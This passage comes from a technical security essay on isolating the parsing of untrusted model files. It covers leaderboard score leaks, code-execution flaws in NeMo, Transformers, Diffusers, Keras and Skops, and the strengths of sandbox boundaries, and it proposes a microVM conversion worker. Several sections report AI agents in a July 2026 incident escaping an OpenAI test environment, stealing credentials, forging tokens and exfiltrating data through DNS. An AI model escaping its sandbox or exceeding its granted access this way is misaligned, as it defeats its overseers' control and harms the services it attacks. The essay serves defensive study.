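Suppose there are 100 secret models, and an entrant's program answers 0.5 for 99 of them and 0.9 for the other. Each answer of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.693 whether the model is poisoned or clean. The answer of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.105 if that model is poisoned and 2.303 if it is clean. The average penalty is therefore about 0.687 if the model is poisoned and 0.709 if it is clean, so the entrant can tell which it is from the published score. Isolating the program cannot prevent this, because the contest has to publish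 scores. NIST limits how often a team can submit, which slows the leak.

Other platforms leave more to the organisers of each contest. Codabench, an open-source contest platform, starts a separate Docker container for every entry, as its *Submission Docker Container Layout* describes. These containers can reach the internet unless the organiser changes a setting, according to its *Compute Worker Management Setup*. By default, then, an entry can send out any test data it can read. Codabench also offers a more unusual safeguard, in which a person checks the scores file before it leaves the worker.

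EvalAI, a similar platform, runs entries and their test environments as containers on Amazon's Kubernetes service, sometimes in the organiser's own Amazon account. Hugging Face's Inference API ran on the same service when Wiz's researchers obtained a node's credentials from inside a customer's pod, so blocking access to the metadata service would be a sensible precaution for organisers. EvalAI's *Host challenge* also asks organisers who use their own account to email EvalAI an access key and its secret. Containers don't protect these emailed keys, which can remain in a mailbox long after the contest ends.

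Grand Challenge, another contest platform, cuts entries off from the internet, which occasionally inconveniences honest entrants. When kbnam (2024) asked in *Docker Container "Time Limit Exceeded" Error in Validation* why a container kept running out of time, another user replied that it was probably trying to download something.

An ordinary leaderboard could combine NIST's offline virtual machine with the two-process design that would suit the conversion Space. Hugging Face could then have accepted Falcon models without reviewing their code, and a bug in a tokenizer parser would have been much less useful to an attacker. The tests would still need protection, because code run by a model inside the virtual machine could tamper with any scoring done there. It would be safest to save the model's answers and score them on a separate machine that has the correct answers and never opens the model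 file.

### After the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face now leaves most of the testing to others. Its *Evaluate on the Hub* describes how users add scores to a model's repository in a small text file. The Hub then displays the scores on the model's page and on the test's leaderboard. The Hub doesn't have to load the model, which removes the risk to Hugging Face's cluster. But a user can now submit a false score without attacking anything, so readers have to rely more on whoever ran the test.

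The people who run the tests now parse the model files, and they may put more at risk than a leaderboard's worker would. In a training course, Hugging Face shows students how to test their own models on machines it rents out and upload the results, using a command that gives the job a token with write access to their account. This is reasonable for a model the student has just trained. If the student later uses the same command on a stranger's model and the file runs malicious code, the attacker can steal the token and change the student's repositories.

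## Research machines that load other people's checkpoints

To compare a new method with someone else's, a researcher usually downloads the other method's checkpoint and loads it with a script. The script may run in a notebook, on a university cluster or on a lab machine. A person has to start it, so the parsing is less automatic than on a hub or a leaderboard. But few people inspect a checkpoint before loading it, and a script that tests forty checkpoints overnight loads them all unattended.

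The script that loads a checkpoint runs under the researcher's own account, so code in a malicious checkpoint can read whatever the researcher can. That may include private datasets, unpublished weights, and tokens for the Hub or a cloud provider. On a cluster, file permissions normally keep users out of each other's files, but research groups often have shared folders that every member can change. An attacker who runs code as one member could replace a checkpoint there and wait for a colleague to load it.

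The usual advice is to prefer safetensors, leave `trust_remote_code` off and use any safe mode the library offers. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in at least seven libraries that let a model's files run code without the user's permission, in several cases despite those precautions.

### Settings that name a function

Three of these libraries relied on Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds program objects from a settings file. The file gives a name and some arguments, and Hydra imports whatever has that name and calls it with those arguments. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks reported that developers who used Hydra to build parts of their models seemed to have overlooked that it will call any function. A model's settings could therefore name a function that runs Python code and supply the code as its argument. Pickle has the same weakness, but here it was in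 a settings file that looks harmless.

NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building AI models, stores a model as an archive containing weights and a settings file. NeMo passed the settings to Hydra without checking them, and had apparently done so since at least 2020. More than 700 models on the Hub used the format in January 2026.

The other two libraries accept weights only in safetensors. Salesforce's Uni2TS, a library for models that forecast time series, took the function's name from the `config.json` file stored with the weights. FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, could also take it from free text in the safetensors file's header. The safetensors reader correctly returned this text, but FlexTok then passed it to Hydra, so a single safetensors file could run code on a researcher's machine.

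All three projects released fixes in 2025, and by that December Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that used the flaws. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, but an attacker can use a name that isn't on it. In Python, the same function can be available under several names, because a module that imports another also exposes its contents. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone. NeMo's fix first requires the name to begin with an approved package, then imports the object and checks what it is and which module defines it.

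Palo Alto Networks found that models on the Hub used more than a hundred Python libraries in October 2025, and that almost fifty of those libraries used Hydra in some way. Those libraries aren't necessarily vulnerable, since Hydra is safe with settings the developer wrote. But a researcher who checks only the weight format has checked only a small part of the software that will read the model.

### A configuration field that fetched code

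The flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library also let attackers run code that wasn't already on the researcher's machine. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces it to how the library read `config.json`, which lists settings such as the number of layers.

Transformers copied almost every field in that file onto an internal object, including fields meant only for the library's own use. One of these selected the code for attention, the step in which a language model relates the parts of its input to each other. If the field's value looked like the name of a Hub repository, Transformers downloaded that repository and imported it as Python code without checking `trust_remote_code`. The developers had protected the public version of this field but missed the internal one.

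Pluto's test model ran code that read cloud credentials and an SSH key (used to log in to other machines) from the user's home directory and contacted an outside server. The model then finished loading with no error or warning.

The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called `kernels`. Over 27 weeks, Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions but only about 1.7 million of `kernels`, less than 1% as many. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of machines, but the `kernels` figure is the better guide to exposure. Pluto argues that the package is most common on GPU machines, which hold the most valuable data. This is plausible, and it makes the flaw more worrying for research clusters than for the average user.

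Sources also differ on which versions had the flaw. Pluto says it first appeared in version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, but OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected.

Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto's report. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine kernel fixes, and the public CVE record appeared 81 days later. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads at that point. Research groups often keep the same library versions throughout a project so that their results stay comparable, and a vague line in the release notes is unlikely to make them upgrade.

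The fix stops model files from setting two of the internal fields. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The second change is the stronger protection because it guards the step that runs the code, so an attacker who found another way to set the field would still need the user's permission.

### A check in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, checked for remote code in its download function. After the download, a separate loader read the files again and decided which code to load. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways to make the loader find code that the check had missed. Public records group these into three flaws.

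In one case, the check and the loader worked out a file's name differently when the user hadn't asked for custom code, so a repository could contain a Python file that the check ignored and the loader ran. The model still worked normally afterwards.

Another flaw matters more on clusters, where people often load a copy that they or a colleague downloaded earlier. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains that loading from a local folder skipped the download function, which contained the check. Any custom component in the folder then ran, even if the user had explicitly refused remote code. The record also covers two variants in which the user loads a model from one place and its custom code from another.

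The remaining flaw was that Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, using the latest version each time. An attacker could add code to the repository between the two requests, after the check had passed. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. They concede that an attacker could not time this correctly for every download, but argue that the owner of a popular repository could occasionally succeed by repeatedly making and undoing the change.

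Suppose such a repository gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, or one every 8.6 seconds. The chance that a change lands in the 0.3-second gap between somebody's two requests is about 0.3 / 8.6, or 3.5%, so the attacker would need about 29 changes on average to catch one person. The attempts would also leave traces, because anybody who began a download while the altered version was up would get an error message about custom code. If the attacker took three seconds to undo each change, about ten people would see that message for each person caught. A researcher can avoid the problem by pinning the model to a commit, because both requests then fetch the same version.

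Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, almost three months before Zaban and Shani published their account. The library now runs the check at the point where it loads outside code, whichever route the code took.

Other programs have failed to respect the same setting:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0, where the loader for an image-matching model called LightGlue let the model's configuration override the user's refusal.
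- NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes two files in vLLM, a program for serving language models, that always turned remote code on when they loaded parts of a model.
- CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports a milder fault, in which Transformers saved a stranger's code to disk before asking for permission but didn't run it.

Each of these programs can load code in many places, and its developers have to apply the user's choice in every one. A researcher who sets the option to "off" can't tell whether the developers have done this.

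### What the user approved and what ran

Digregorio and colleagues chose to examine Keras and Skops because both libraries could restore a complete model and were described as doing so securely. Before their work, Keras's safe mode had no recorded flaws and Skops had only one. They found three more in each library by reading the code, so the earlier counts were probably low because few people had looked.

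Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file and refuses to load it until the researcher approves them. In two of the three Skops flaws, the loader didn't use the listed name to choose what to run, so even a careful reviewer would have approved the file. In one, the file could show an ordinary type, such as Python's integer, while the loader used another field to reach powerful functions inside Python. In the other, the file could give a harmless-looking module name, which the loader ignored in favour of a standard module that can call other functions.

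The third flaw was in the Skops feature that writes a model card, the page describing a model. The feature opened the model file and, if it wasn't a ZIP archive, silently switched to Joblib, which uses pickle. The switch depended on the file's contents, so a pickle with the `.skops` extension ran its code. Skops fixed the first two flaws in version 0.12.0 and the third in 0.13.0, which uses Joblib for model cards only if the user allows it.

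Keras was also hard to fix. After the researchers bypassed its list of trusted modules, the developers required each imported object to be a type that Keras can save, and blocked several of Keras's own utilities by name. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" for this purpose in Python, because "models are code".

PyTorch's restricted reader performs a much narrower task, but it has also failed once. A public record from April 2025 described a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with `weights_only` turned on.

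### How far people trust a safe mode

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people, reached mostly through social media and direct contact, to find out how such settings affect users. They did not tell participants that the study was about security. The results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models, of whom 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields.

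Participants saw four short scripts that loaded a shared model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. The scripts in each pair differed only in the security setting. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each script, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
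| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 |

Both increases in comfort are too large to put down to chance, and the one for Keras is much larger. With safe mode on, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried, compared with four of the other 44 participants.

Some of the extra comfort is justified, because both settings block attacks that would otherwise work. The more troubling result is that people felt safer with Keras's safe mode than with PyTorch's restricted reader, which allows far less. The word "safe" may have influenced them. They may also have been responding to a real risk, because the PyTorch script came with a note that the user would have to supply the model's code separately, perhaps from a shared source. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a test that showed people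 the same setting under a neutral name could.

Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and may not represent machine-learning researchers in general. Still, it suggests that developers should be careful about calling a setting "safe" when it only blocks the attacks they know about.

### How many models need their own code

Researchers are more likely than most users to want a model that requires remote code, because they often study new designs. Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories on five hubs that had a custom-code tag or contained the kinds of Python files that loaders run. They included everything from OpenMMLab, a small collection of mostly computer-vision projects with its own loading library.

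| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The low shares on the three large hubs understate how often a researcher will meet the problem. Hugging Face's total includes huge numbers of copies and variants of older designs, while custom code is common in prominent new models. The study's example is DeepSeek-R1, a widely used reasoning model that users load with remote code turned on. In April 2025 alone, users created 4,898 Hugging Face repositories with custom code.

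Siddiq and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in the roughly 67,000 Python files that could run during loading. One tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, most often for opening pickles or similar data unsafely. A search for known malware patterns produced mostly irrelevant matches, and on Hugging Face more than four-fifths of them were for a 3D-graphics file format. The study is better evidence of careless code than of deliberate attacks. Careless code still matters on a research machine, because a well-meaning author's script may open a pickle that someone else has tampered with.

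None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while a model loads. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions before accepting them, and PyTorch Hub can prompt users to confirm that they trust a repository. After these checks, the code runs with whatever access the user's account has.

### Notebooks, clusters and ordinary accounts

Kaggle's hosted notebooks automatically give researchers some separation. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for models that Kaggle's users upload, and concluded that security depends mainly on notebook isolation. A malicious checkpoint in a Kaggle notebook can't read the files on the researcher's laptop, but it can read whatever the researcher has brought into the notebook, such as a private dataset or an access token. The isolation works best for trying out an unfamiliar model in a notebook that contains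 nothing else.

Researchers on university clusters often use containers to get the right software versions, which can give a false impression of isolation. Apptainer, a container program designed for such clusters, runs under the researcher's own account and by default makes their home directory available inside the container. This makes it easy to read data and save results, but it also lets code in a malicious checkpoint read the researcher's SSH keys and saved tokens.

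Many clusters don't connect their computing nodes to the internet, so researchers download models on another machine first. The missing connection would have stopped the Transformers attack in most cases, because the library couldn't have fetched the attacker's code. The attacks on NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok would still have worked, because they called functions that were already installed, and so would the attack on diffusers through a local folder. Malicious code on an offline node would have trouble sending stolen files anywhere, but it could edit a startup script in the shared home directory. The script would run when the researcher next logged in to a machine with internet access.

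A rule that allows connections only to Hugging Face can still let stolen data out. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes models, found by JFrog in November, that stole credentials from anyone who loaded them with remote code turned on. They sent what they stole to Hugging Face, as the agents in the July breach had done. JFrog found no real victims. The malware first stole credentials from the machine of the AI agent that had written it, 14 seconds after the upload.

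On an ordinary laptop or laboratory workstation, the checkpoint, the unpublished paper and the cloud credentials usually all belong to the same account, with nothing separating them. Pluto recommends loading models in a container that has no credentials, no outbound connections and access to very few files. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, quotes Jeremy Powell, the head of security at Sumo Logic, who similarly recommends "unglamorous" defences such as limiting outgoing traffic and managing credentials carefully.

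### What separation costs a researcher

Researchers have good reasons to dislike these precautions. If they refuse a model's custom code, they may have to reimplement the architecture from a paper's description, which takes time and can introduce errors that spoil a comparison. Isolation also makes their work harder. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about the remote-code settings and found many complaints about software that wouldn't load a model or hosting platforms that wouldn't run its code. Some developers copied repositories and edited the files, or altered the library, to get around the setting. Others mistakenly thought that turning it on only let the library read a model's metadata.

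Reproducibility is the stronger argument for keeping old formats and library versions. To repeat an old experiment exactly, a researcher may need the original file format and library version, including the library's known flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer Keras 3 releases, even after version 3.9 brought important security fixes. They caution that this isn't proof of slow adoption. If these users upgrade, they may end up running a different experiment.

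Old software that is needed to reproduce results is better isolated than run in an ordinary account. A container can preserve an old library version for years, and that version's flaws do much less harm if the container has no credentials and no access to the home directory. Pinning a model to a commit helps both reproducibility and security.

The effort required also depends on the model. If a checkpoint contains only weights for a design that the library already supports, a researcher can open it once in an isolated job, save the tensors as safetensors and use the new file normally after that. The conversion may take a few minutes. A model with its own code takes more work to handle safely because the code runs every time the model is loaded. The researcher has to keep the model isolated throughout the project, or read the code and pin that exact version.

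A cluster's administrators could offer a ready-made type of job for untrusted models, with access only to a GPU, one folder for the model and one for the results. A few people who understand the system would set it up, and researchers could use it by changing a line in their scripts. Doctoral students can't realistically be expected to each design such a setup alone, especially when colleagues whose files are in the same shared folder are also at risk.

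## The isolation these services use, compared

An administrator who sets up a special job type for untrusted models has to decide how to isolate the parser. The table shows the isolation used in the main cases so far. "Unknown" means the operator hasn't published the details.

| Service | What starts the parsing | What did the harm | What the process could reach | Boundary that failed or was missing |
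|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's scanners | An upload | Nothing shown beyond missed malware | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face's conversion Space, 2024 | Any user naming a model | A pickle | The bot's token, users' private tokens, the internet | None between the file reader and the tokens |
| Hugging Face's Inference API, 2024 | A request to a customer's model | A pickle | The metadata service and the node's identity | No block between pods and the metadata service |
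| Hugging Face's dataset workers, 2026 | Publishing a dataset | An HDF5 reference to local files, then a template | Production credentials, the metadata service, the cluster's control system | The loader's own checks, then the cluster's permissions |
| Replicate, 2024 | Running a customer's model | The customer's own container | A neighbouring container's connection to a shared queue | The containers shared a network |
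| SAP AI Core | A customer's training job | The customer's own code | The internal network, other customers' data and keys | A network filter in the same pod as the customer's code |
| Vertex AI, 2024 | Deploying a model | A substituted container image | The customer's other models | None between one customer's models |
| Azure AI Foundry, 2025 | Deploying a model from the catalogue | Files under an abandoned name | The endpoint's permissions in the customer's account | No check on who owned the name |
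| SGLang, 2026 | A reranking request | A chat template | Whatever the server's account can reach | No sandbox around the template |
| Ollama, 2026 | A request to convert an uploaded file | A read past the end of a buffer | Users' prompts, environment variables, outside addresses | None between the conversion and other users' data |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Submitting a model's name | Nothing shown | Unknown, on a cluster that also did other work | Unknown |
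| Research machines | A researcher's script | Settings files, custom code, pickles | The researcher's files and tokens | Usually none |

As far as the published accounts show, none of these attacks needed a bug in the kernel or the container software. The attackers mostly used something the operator had left accessible, such as a token, a network address or a broad permission.

SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, ran each customer's training job in the same pod as a container that filtered the pod's network traffic. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes how Wiz's researchers got past this filter. The filter exempted its own traffic, which it recognised by a user number. SAP let customers change the pod's settings, including the number their job ran under, so a job using the filter's number could bypass it. Once past the filter, the researchers found other customers'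 training data on open file shares, and an installation service that required no login. That service gave them control of the cluster and access to every customer's cloud keys.

### What each boundary stops

A program can do very little without the kernel. It has to make a request, called a system call, to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. The usual isolation boundaries differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and how many of them get through.

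The weakest isolation is a filter around a single process. Linux's seccomp feature restricts a process to a list of allowed system calls. A parser needs few of them, so a strict filter can stop code in a malicious pickle from starting programs or opening network connections. But seccomp can't filter file access by path, so a crafted HDF5 file could still make the parser read the server's secrets. An operator could open the upload first and then block the process from opening anything else, but many Python libraries open other files while they run.

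General-purpose filters have to suit almost every program, so they are much looser. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found that the default filter in Docker, a popular container program, allows 361 system calls without conditions.

A container also restricts which files, processes and networks a program can see, and can limit its memory and processor time. But containers share the host's kernel, and a bug in the kernel can let an attacker out. According to iximiuz Labs, the agents in the July 2026 incident took over a package server running in a container, then escaped through a flaw in the Linux kernel, before they reached Hugging Face.

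gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. An attacker then has to find a bug in gVisor and get through the seccomp filter around it. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates this as weaker than a virtual machine because the host still handles some of the calls.

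A microVM has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware. As *SideKernel* (2026) points out, an attacker who takes over that kernel must still break the monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Amazon built a monitor for microVMs called Firecracker and uses it for Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code. Firecracker imitates only a few devices, so an attacker has less code to search for bugs. Kata Containers runs each ordinary container in a lightweight virtual machine.

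A separate physical machine also removes the shared monitor and hardware. A separate cloud account limits the permissions an attacker can steal, even if the machine is compromised. But a shared credential can undo either kind of separation. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that one credential gave the agents full control of two of Hugging Face's several clusters within a second.

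Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured five sandbox products on one machine with default settings:

| Product | Boundary | System calls the product may make to the host | Known kernel weak points reachable, of 14 | Details of the host leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Second kernel | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | No filter | 11 | 0 |
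| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | Filtered, number unknown | 12 | 1 |
| Daytona | Container | No filter | 11 | 10 |

By weak-point count, gVisor did better than Firecracker, and two of the microVM products did no better than the container, contrary to the usual order of strength. This may be partly because a microVM's own kernel answers many of these calls, so an attacker who exploits that kernel still hasn't reached the host. But the products' settings also explain some of the difference. Arrakis, for example, lets programs inside the virtual machine use the device for creating more virtual machines, which exposes additional code. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's filter.

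Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that E2B's self-hosted version had used the same Firecracker release by default for 399 days. An operator who chooses a strong boundary still has to check its settings and keep it up to date. They considered one organisation running untrusted code on its own machines and left out services that several customers share, so their numbers are only a rough guide for a model hub.

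### Why GPUs complicate this

Containers usually get GPU access through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs part of each container's startup on the host with full privileges. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this process, CVE-2025-23266. The privileged program inherited settings from the container image, including one that can make a program load extra code. The image could also supply that code, so an attacker could take over the host without corrupting memory.

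INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. It affected versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin two months later, in July 2025. NVIDIA warned in its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that attackers could tamper with data as well as read it. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit in 2024, and says that escapes of this kind gave it access to customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

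The 2025 attack requires a crafted container image. A customer who can upload only weights doesn't control the image, and code in a pickle runs too late to affect how its own container started. The flaw was therefore most dangerous for services that accept whole containers from customers.

Wiz concludes that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and recommends at least one stronger boundary, such as virtualisation. Such a boundary is harder to add when the service uses a GPU. Firecracker leaves out GPU support to save memory and start faster, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). An operator can use a heavier virtual machine and give it a whole GPU, but then other customers can't use that GPU at the same time. gVisor can run GPU programs, but it has to pass their requests to NVIDIA's real driver, so an attacker could still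 exploit a bug in the driver.

Much of the parsing, including scanning files, converting them and previewing datasets, doesn't need a GPU. A provider could convert each upload in a microVM without a GPU, then send only the converted file to its GPU machines. This wouldn't work for models that need their own code, because that code has to run wherever the model does.

### Secrets inside the boundary

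Putting Hugging Face's dataset worker in a microVM would not have stopped the first leak in July 2026, because the worker's environment variables would have been inside the microVM too.

Once the agents could run code, according to trackr.live, nearly every further step used a credential that the systems accepted or a permission that somebody had already granted. The agents obtained 24-hour tokens for a storage program that had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. They used that permission to create a privileged pod, took over the node beneath it, and then spread to 11 nodes. They also read the cluster's secrets, one of which held 136 keys. The secrets included the signing key they used to forge access tokens. Unlike a stolen token, which eventually expires, a stolen signing key works until the operator replaces it and every service stops accepting the old one.

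Some of Hugging Face's limits held. The security company Anzenna notes that the node's identity could view cloud resources but not change them, and that Amazon denied every attempt to change them. Another rule prevented the agents from making harmful changes to Hugging Face's build scripts, even though they had permission to write to the repositories. These limits still worked after the agents had stolen an identity because they restricted what that identity could do.

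Network access can also undermine strong isolation. The agents started in an OpenAI test environment with no direct internet access, but they could reach a package server that fetched files from outside. They later worked from sandboxes that a Modal customer had left open for anyone to run code in, so they didn't need to break Modal's own isolation. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that this isolation was not compromised.

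A small gap in the network rules can be enough to let data out. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation from September 2026, reports that the agents also sent data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A worker that can't open web pages may therefore still be able to leak data if it can look up names.

### A worker for one conversion

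Suppose a service converts strangers' PyTorch pickles to safetensors. The following design builds on the two-process split suggested for the conversion Space, and gives the program that opens the pickle almost nothing to steal:

1. A downloader fetches the model at a fixed commit, with a credential that can read only that model. It stores the file without parsing it.
2. The host starts a new microVM from a standard image, with the pickle on a read-only disk and a second, empty disk for the result. The microVM has no network connection and no credentials.
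3. A process inside it, under a strict seccomp filter, opens the pickle with PyTorch's restricted reader and writes one safetensors file.
4. The host destroys the microVM when the job finishes or exceeds its limits.
5. A checker in another sandbox, also without credentials, examines the result.
6. A publisher, which holds the bot's token, proposes the checked file to the repository in the original request. It never opens the pickle.

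*Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that Firecracker suits this design because the host can choose which channels to give the virtual machine. The worker should return its result as plain bytes. If it wrote the result to a disk with a file system instead, the host's kernel would have to parse that file system, which an attacker might have crafted.

A service can base its disk, memory and time limits on the size of the model. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so the service might allow a 15-gigabyte output disk and 32 gigabytes of memory. At 500 megabytes a second, reading the file and writing the new one take 28 seconds each. A ten-minute limit would leave plenty of time for slow jobs.

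The checker can be a short program that reads the header, within a size limit, and works out how many bytes each tensor should occupy. For instance, a tensor of 4,096 × 4,096 two-byte numbers needs 33,554,432 bytes. The checker checks this arithmetic for overflow, and rejects the file if tensors overlap or any data follows the last one. It can also discard free text in the header, which is where the attack on FlexTok was hidden.

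### The earlier attacks against this worker

The next table assumes that the worker also accepts HDF5 and GGUF files, using parsers with the flaws described earlier.

| Attack | What happens |
|---|---|
| HiddenLayer's pickle | The restricted reader rejects it. Even if it got past the reader, its code would find no token and no network. |
| Taking over later users' conversions | Fails, because the host destroys the microVM after one job. |
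| An HDF5 reference to local files | The read succeeds, but the only files available are the worker's own software and the upload. |
| Template injection | The command runs in a microVM with nothing to steal. |
| A request to the metadata service | Fails, because there is no network. |
| Hijacking a neighbour's connection, as at Replicate | Fails for the same reason. |
| Ollama's read past a buffer | Stray memory still ends up in the output, but it comes only from the same job. |
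| An overflow in llama.cpp's parser | The attacker may control the process, but needs another flaw to leave the microVM. |
| A file that exhausts memory or never finishes loading | It wastes one job's resources until the host stops it. |
| Altered weights | The attack survives, but only in the model that contained the malicious file. |
| Hidden instructions in a chat template | They survive if the service copies the template. |

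Isolation doesn't stop the last two attacks because they harm whoever uses the model, not the service that converts it. It also doesn't help when an attacker takes over an abandoned account name. Fetching a fixed commit stops the attacker from swapping the files during a job, but it doesn't help if the attacker already owned the name when the job began.

An unreliable memory exploit would still work eventually if the attacker uploaded it often enough. Starting a new microVM for each job even gives the attacker another guess every time, but a successful exploit would only give them control of an empty machine.

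An attacker who could also exploit a flaw in Firecracker could reach the host and any other jobs running on it. The host should have few permissions, ideally in a separate cloud account, and private models should run on different hosts from public ones. The checker is the other likely target, because an attacker who controls the microVM also controls every byte of its output.

Attackers could still waste the service's money. A thousand jobs that each ran for the full ten minutes would use about 167 hours of computing time, so the service also needs a limit for each account.

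An inference provider can't use this design unchanged, because its models have to keep running and receive prompts. It can still block outgoing connections and give each customer a separate virtual machine. But a malicious model would receive every prompt its users sent and could alter the answers. If the model's owner also had access to it, the model could include other users' prompts in its replies to the owner.

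### What isolation costs

Firecracker takes a few hundred milliseconds at most to start, according to *Tracekit Box*. A 300-millisecond start would add about half a percent to the 56-second conversion above, but the delay matters more for quick jobs. Half of PickleScan's scans took 0.07 seconds or less in Ali and Case's tests, so starting a microVM for one file could take four times as long as scanning it. A hub could scan all the files from one upload in the same microVM, since they come from the same person. A service that shows dataset previews could start a few microVMs in advance and use each one once.

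gVisor slows programs down because it handles each system call itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's AI agents, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. The agents' requests to a language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the delay added at most 1%. That tells us little about a parser that makes thousands of small reads. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, a short Python script that loaded two data libraries made about 9,000 system calls per run in an ordinary container. If gVisor added two microseconds to each, which is only an illustration, the script would take 18 milliseconds longer.

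Idle GPUs are probably the largest expense. Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* gives about $730 a month, or roughly $1 an hour, as the price of a small GPU server that is always on. A customer who has the server alone and uses it 5% of the time pays about $20 per hour of use. Ten such customers sharing it would together use it half the time and pay about $2 per hour of use.

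The conversion worker avoids that expense because it needs no GPU. Its main burden is the engineering work of splitting one program into several and keeping the microVM's software up to date. That work seems modest for a company that already runs thousands of containers, but it may be too much for a volunteer with a conversion Space.

### Simple formats and memory-safe parsers

A service can also reduce the danger by accepting fewer formats. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends safetensors for models and the table format Parquet for datasets, rather than relying on scanners to find bad files in riskier formats. If a hub refused pickles, uploaders would have to convert their own files before publishing them. Conversion is safest when people do it to pickles they made themselves, since they aren't opening a stranger's file.

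Many existing models have no active owner to convert them, so somebody else has to open the pickle. Researchers who need the original file to repeat an experiment would also be worse off. And a rule about weights doesn't cover the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, which were enough for the attacks on Transformers and SGLang.

Besides isolating parsers, developers can write them in memory-safe languages. This can turn an overflow like llama.cpp's into a controlled stop, as Rust did for safetensors, but only if developers don't bypass the language's checks, as Ollama's developers did.

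A memory-safe language would not have prevented most of the cases in the first table, or the NVIDIA escape, because they didn't involve memory corruption. Rewriting an old library such as HDF5 would also take years, and the new version could fail to read files that scientists still need.

Memory-safe parsers make the most sense for small, new programs, such as the checker or a page that lists the tensors in a safetensors file. A Rust program that reads only the file's header, with a size limit and no credentials, could reasonably run in an ordinary container. A service that opens pickles or HDF5 files has far more code to worry about, so a microVM is well worth the extra few hundred milliseconds.
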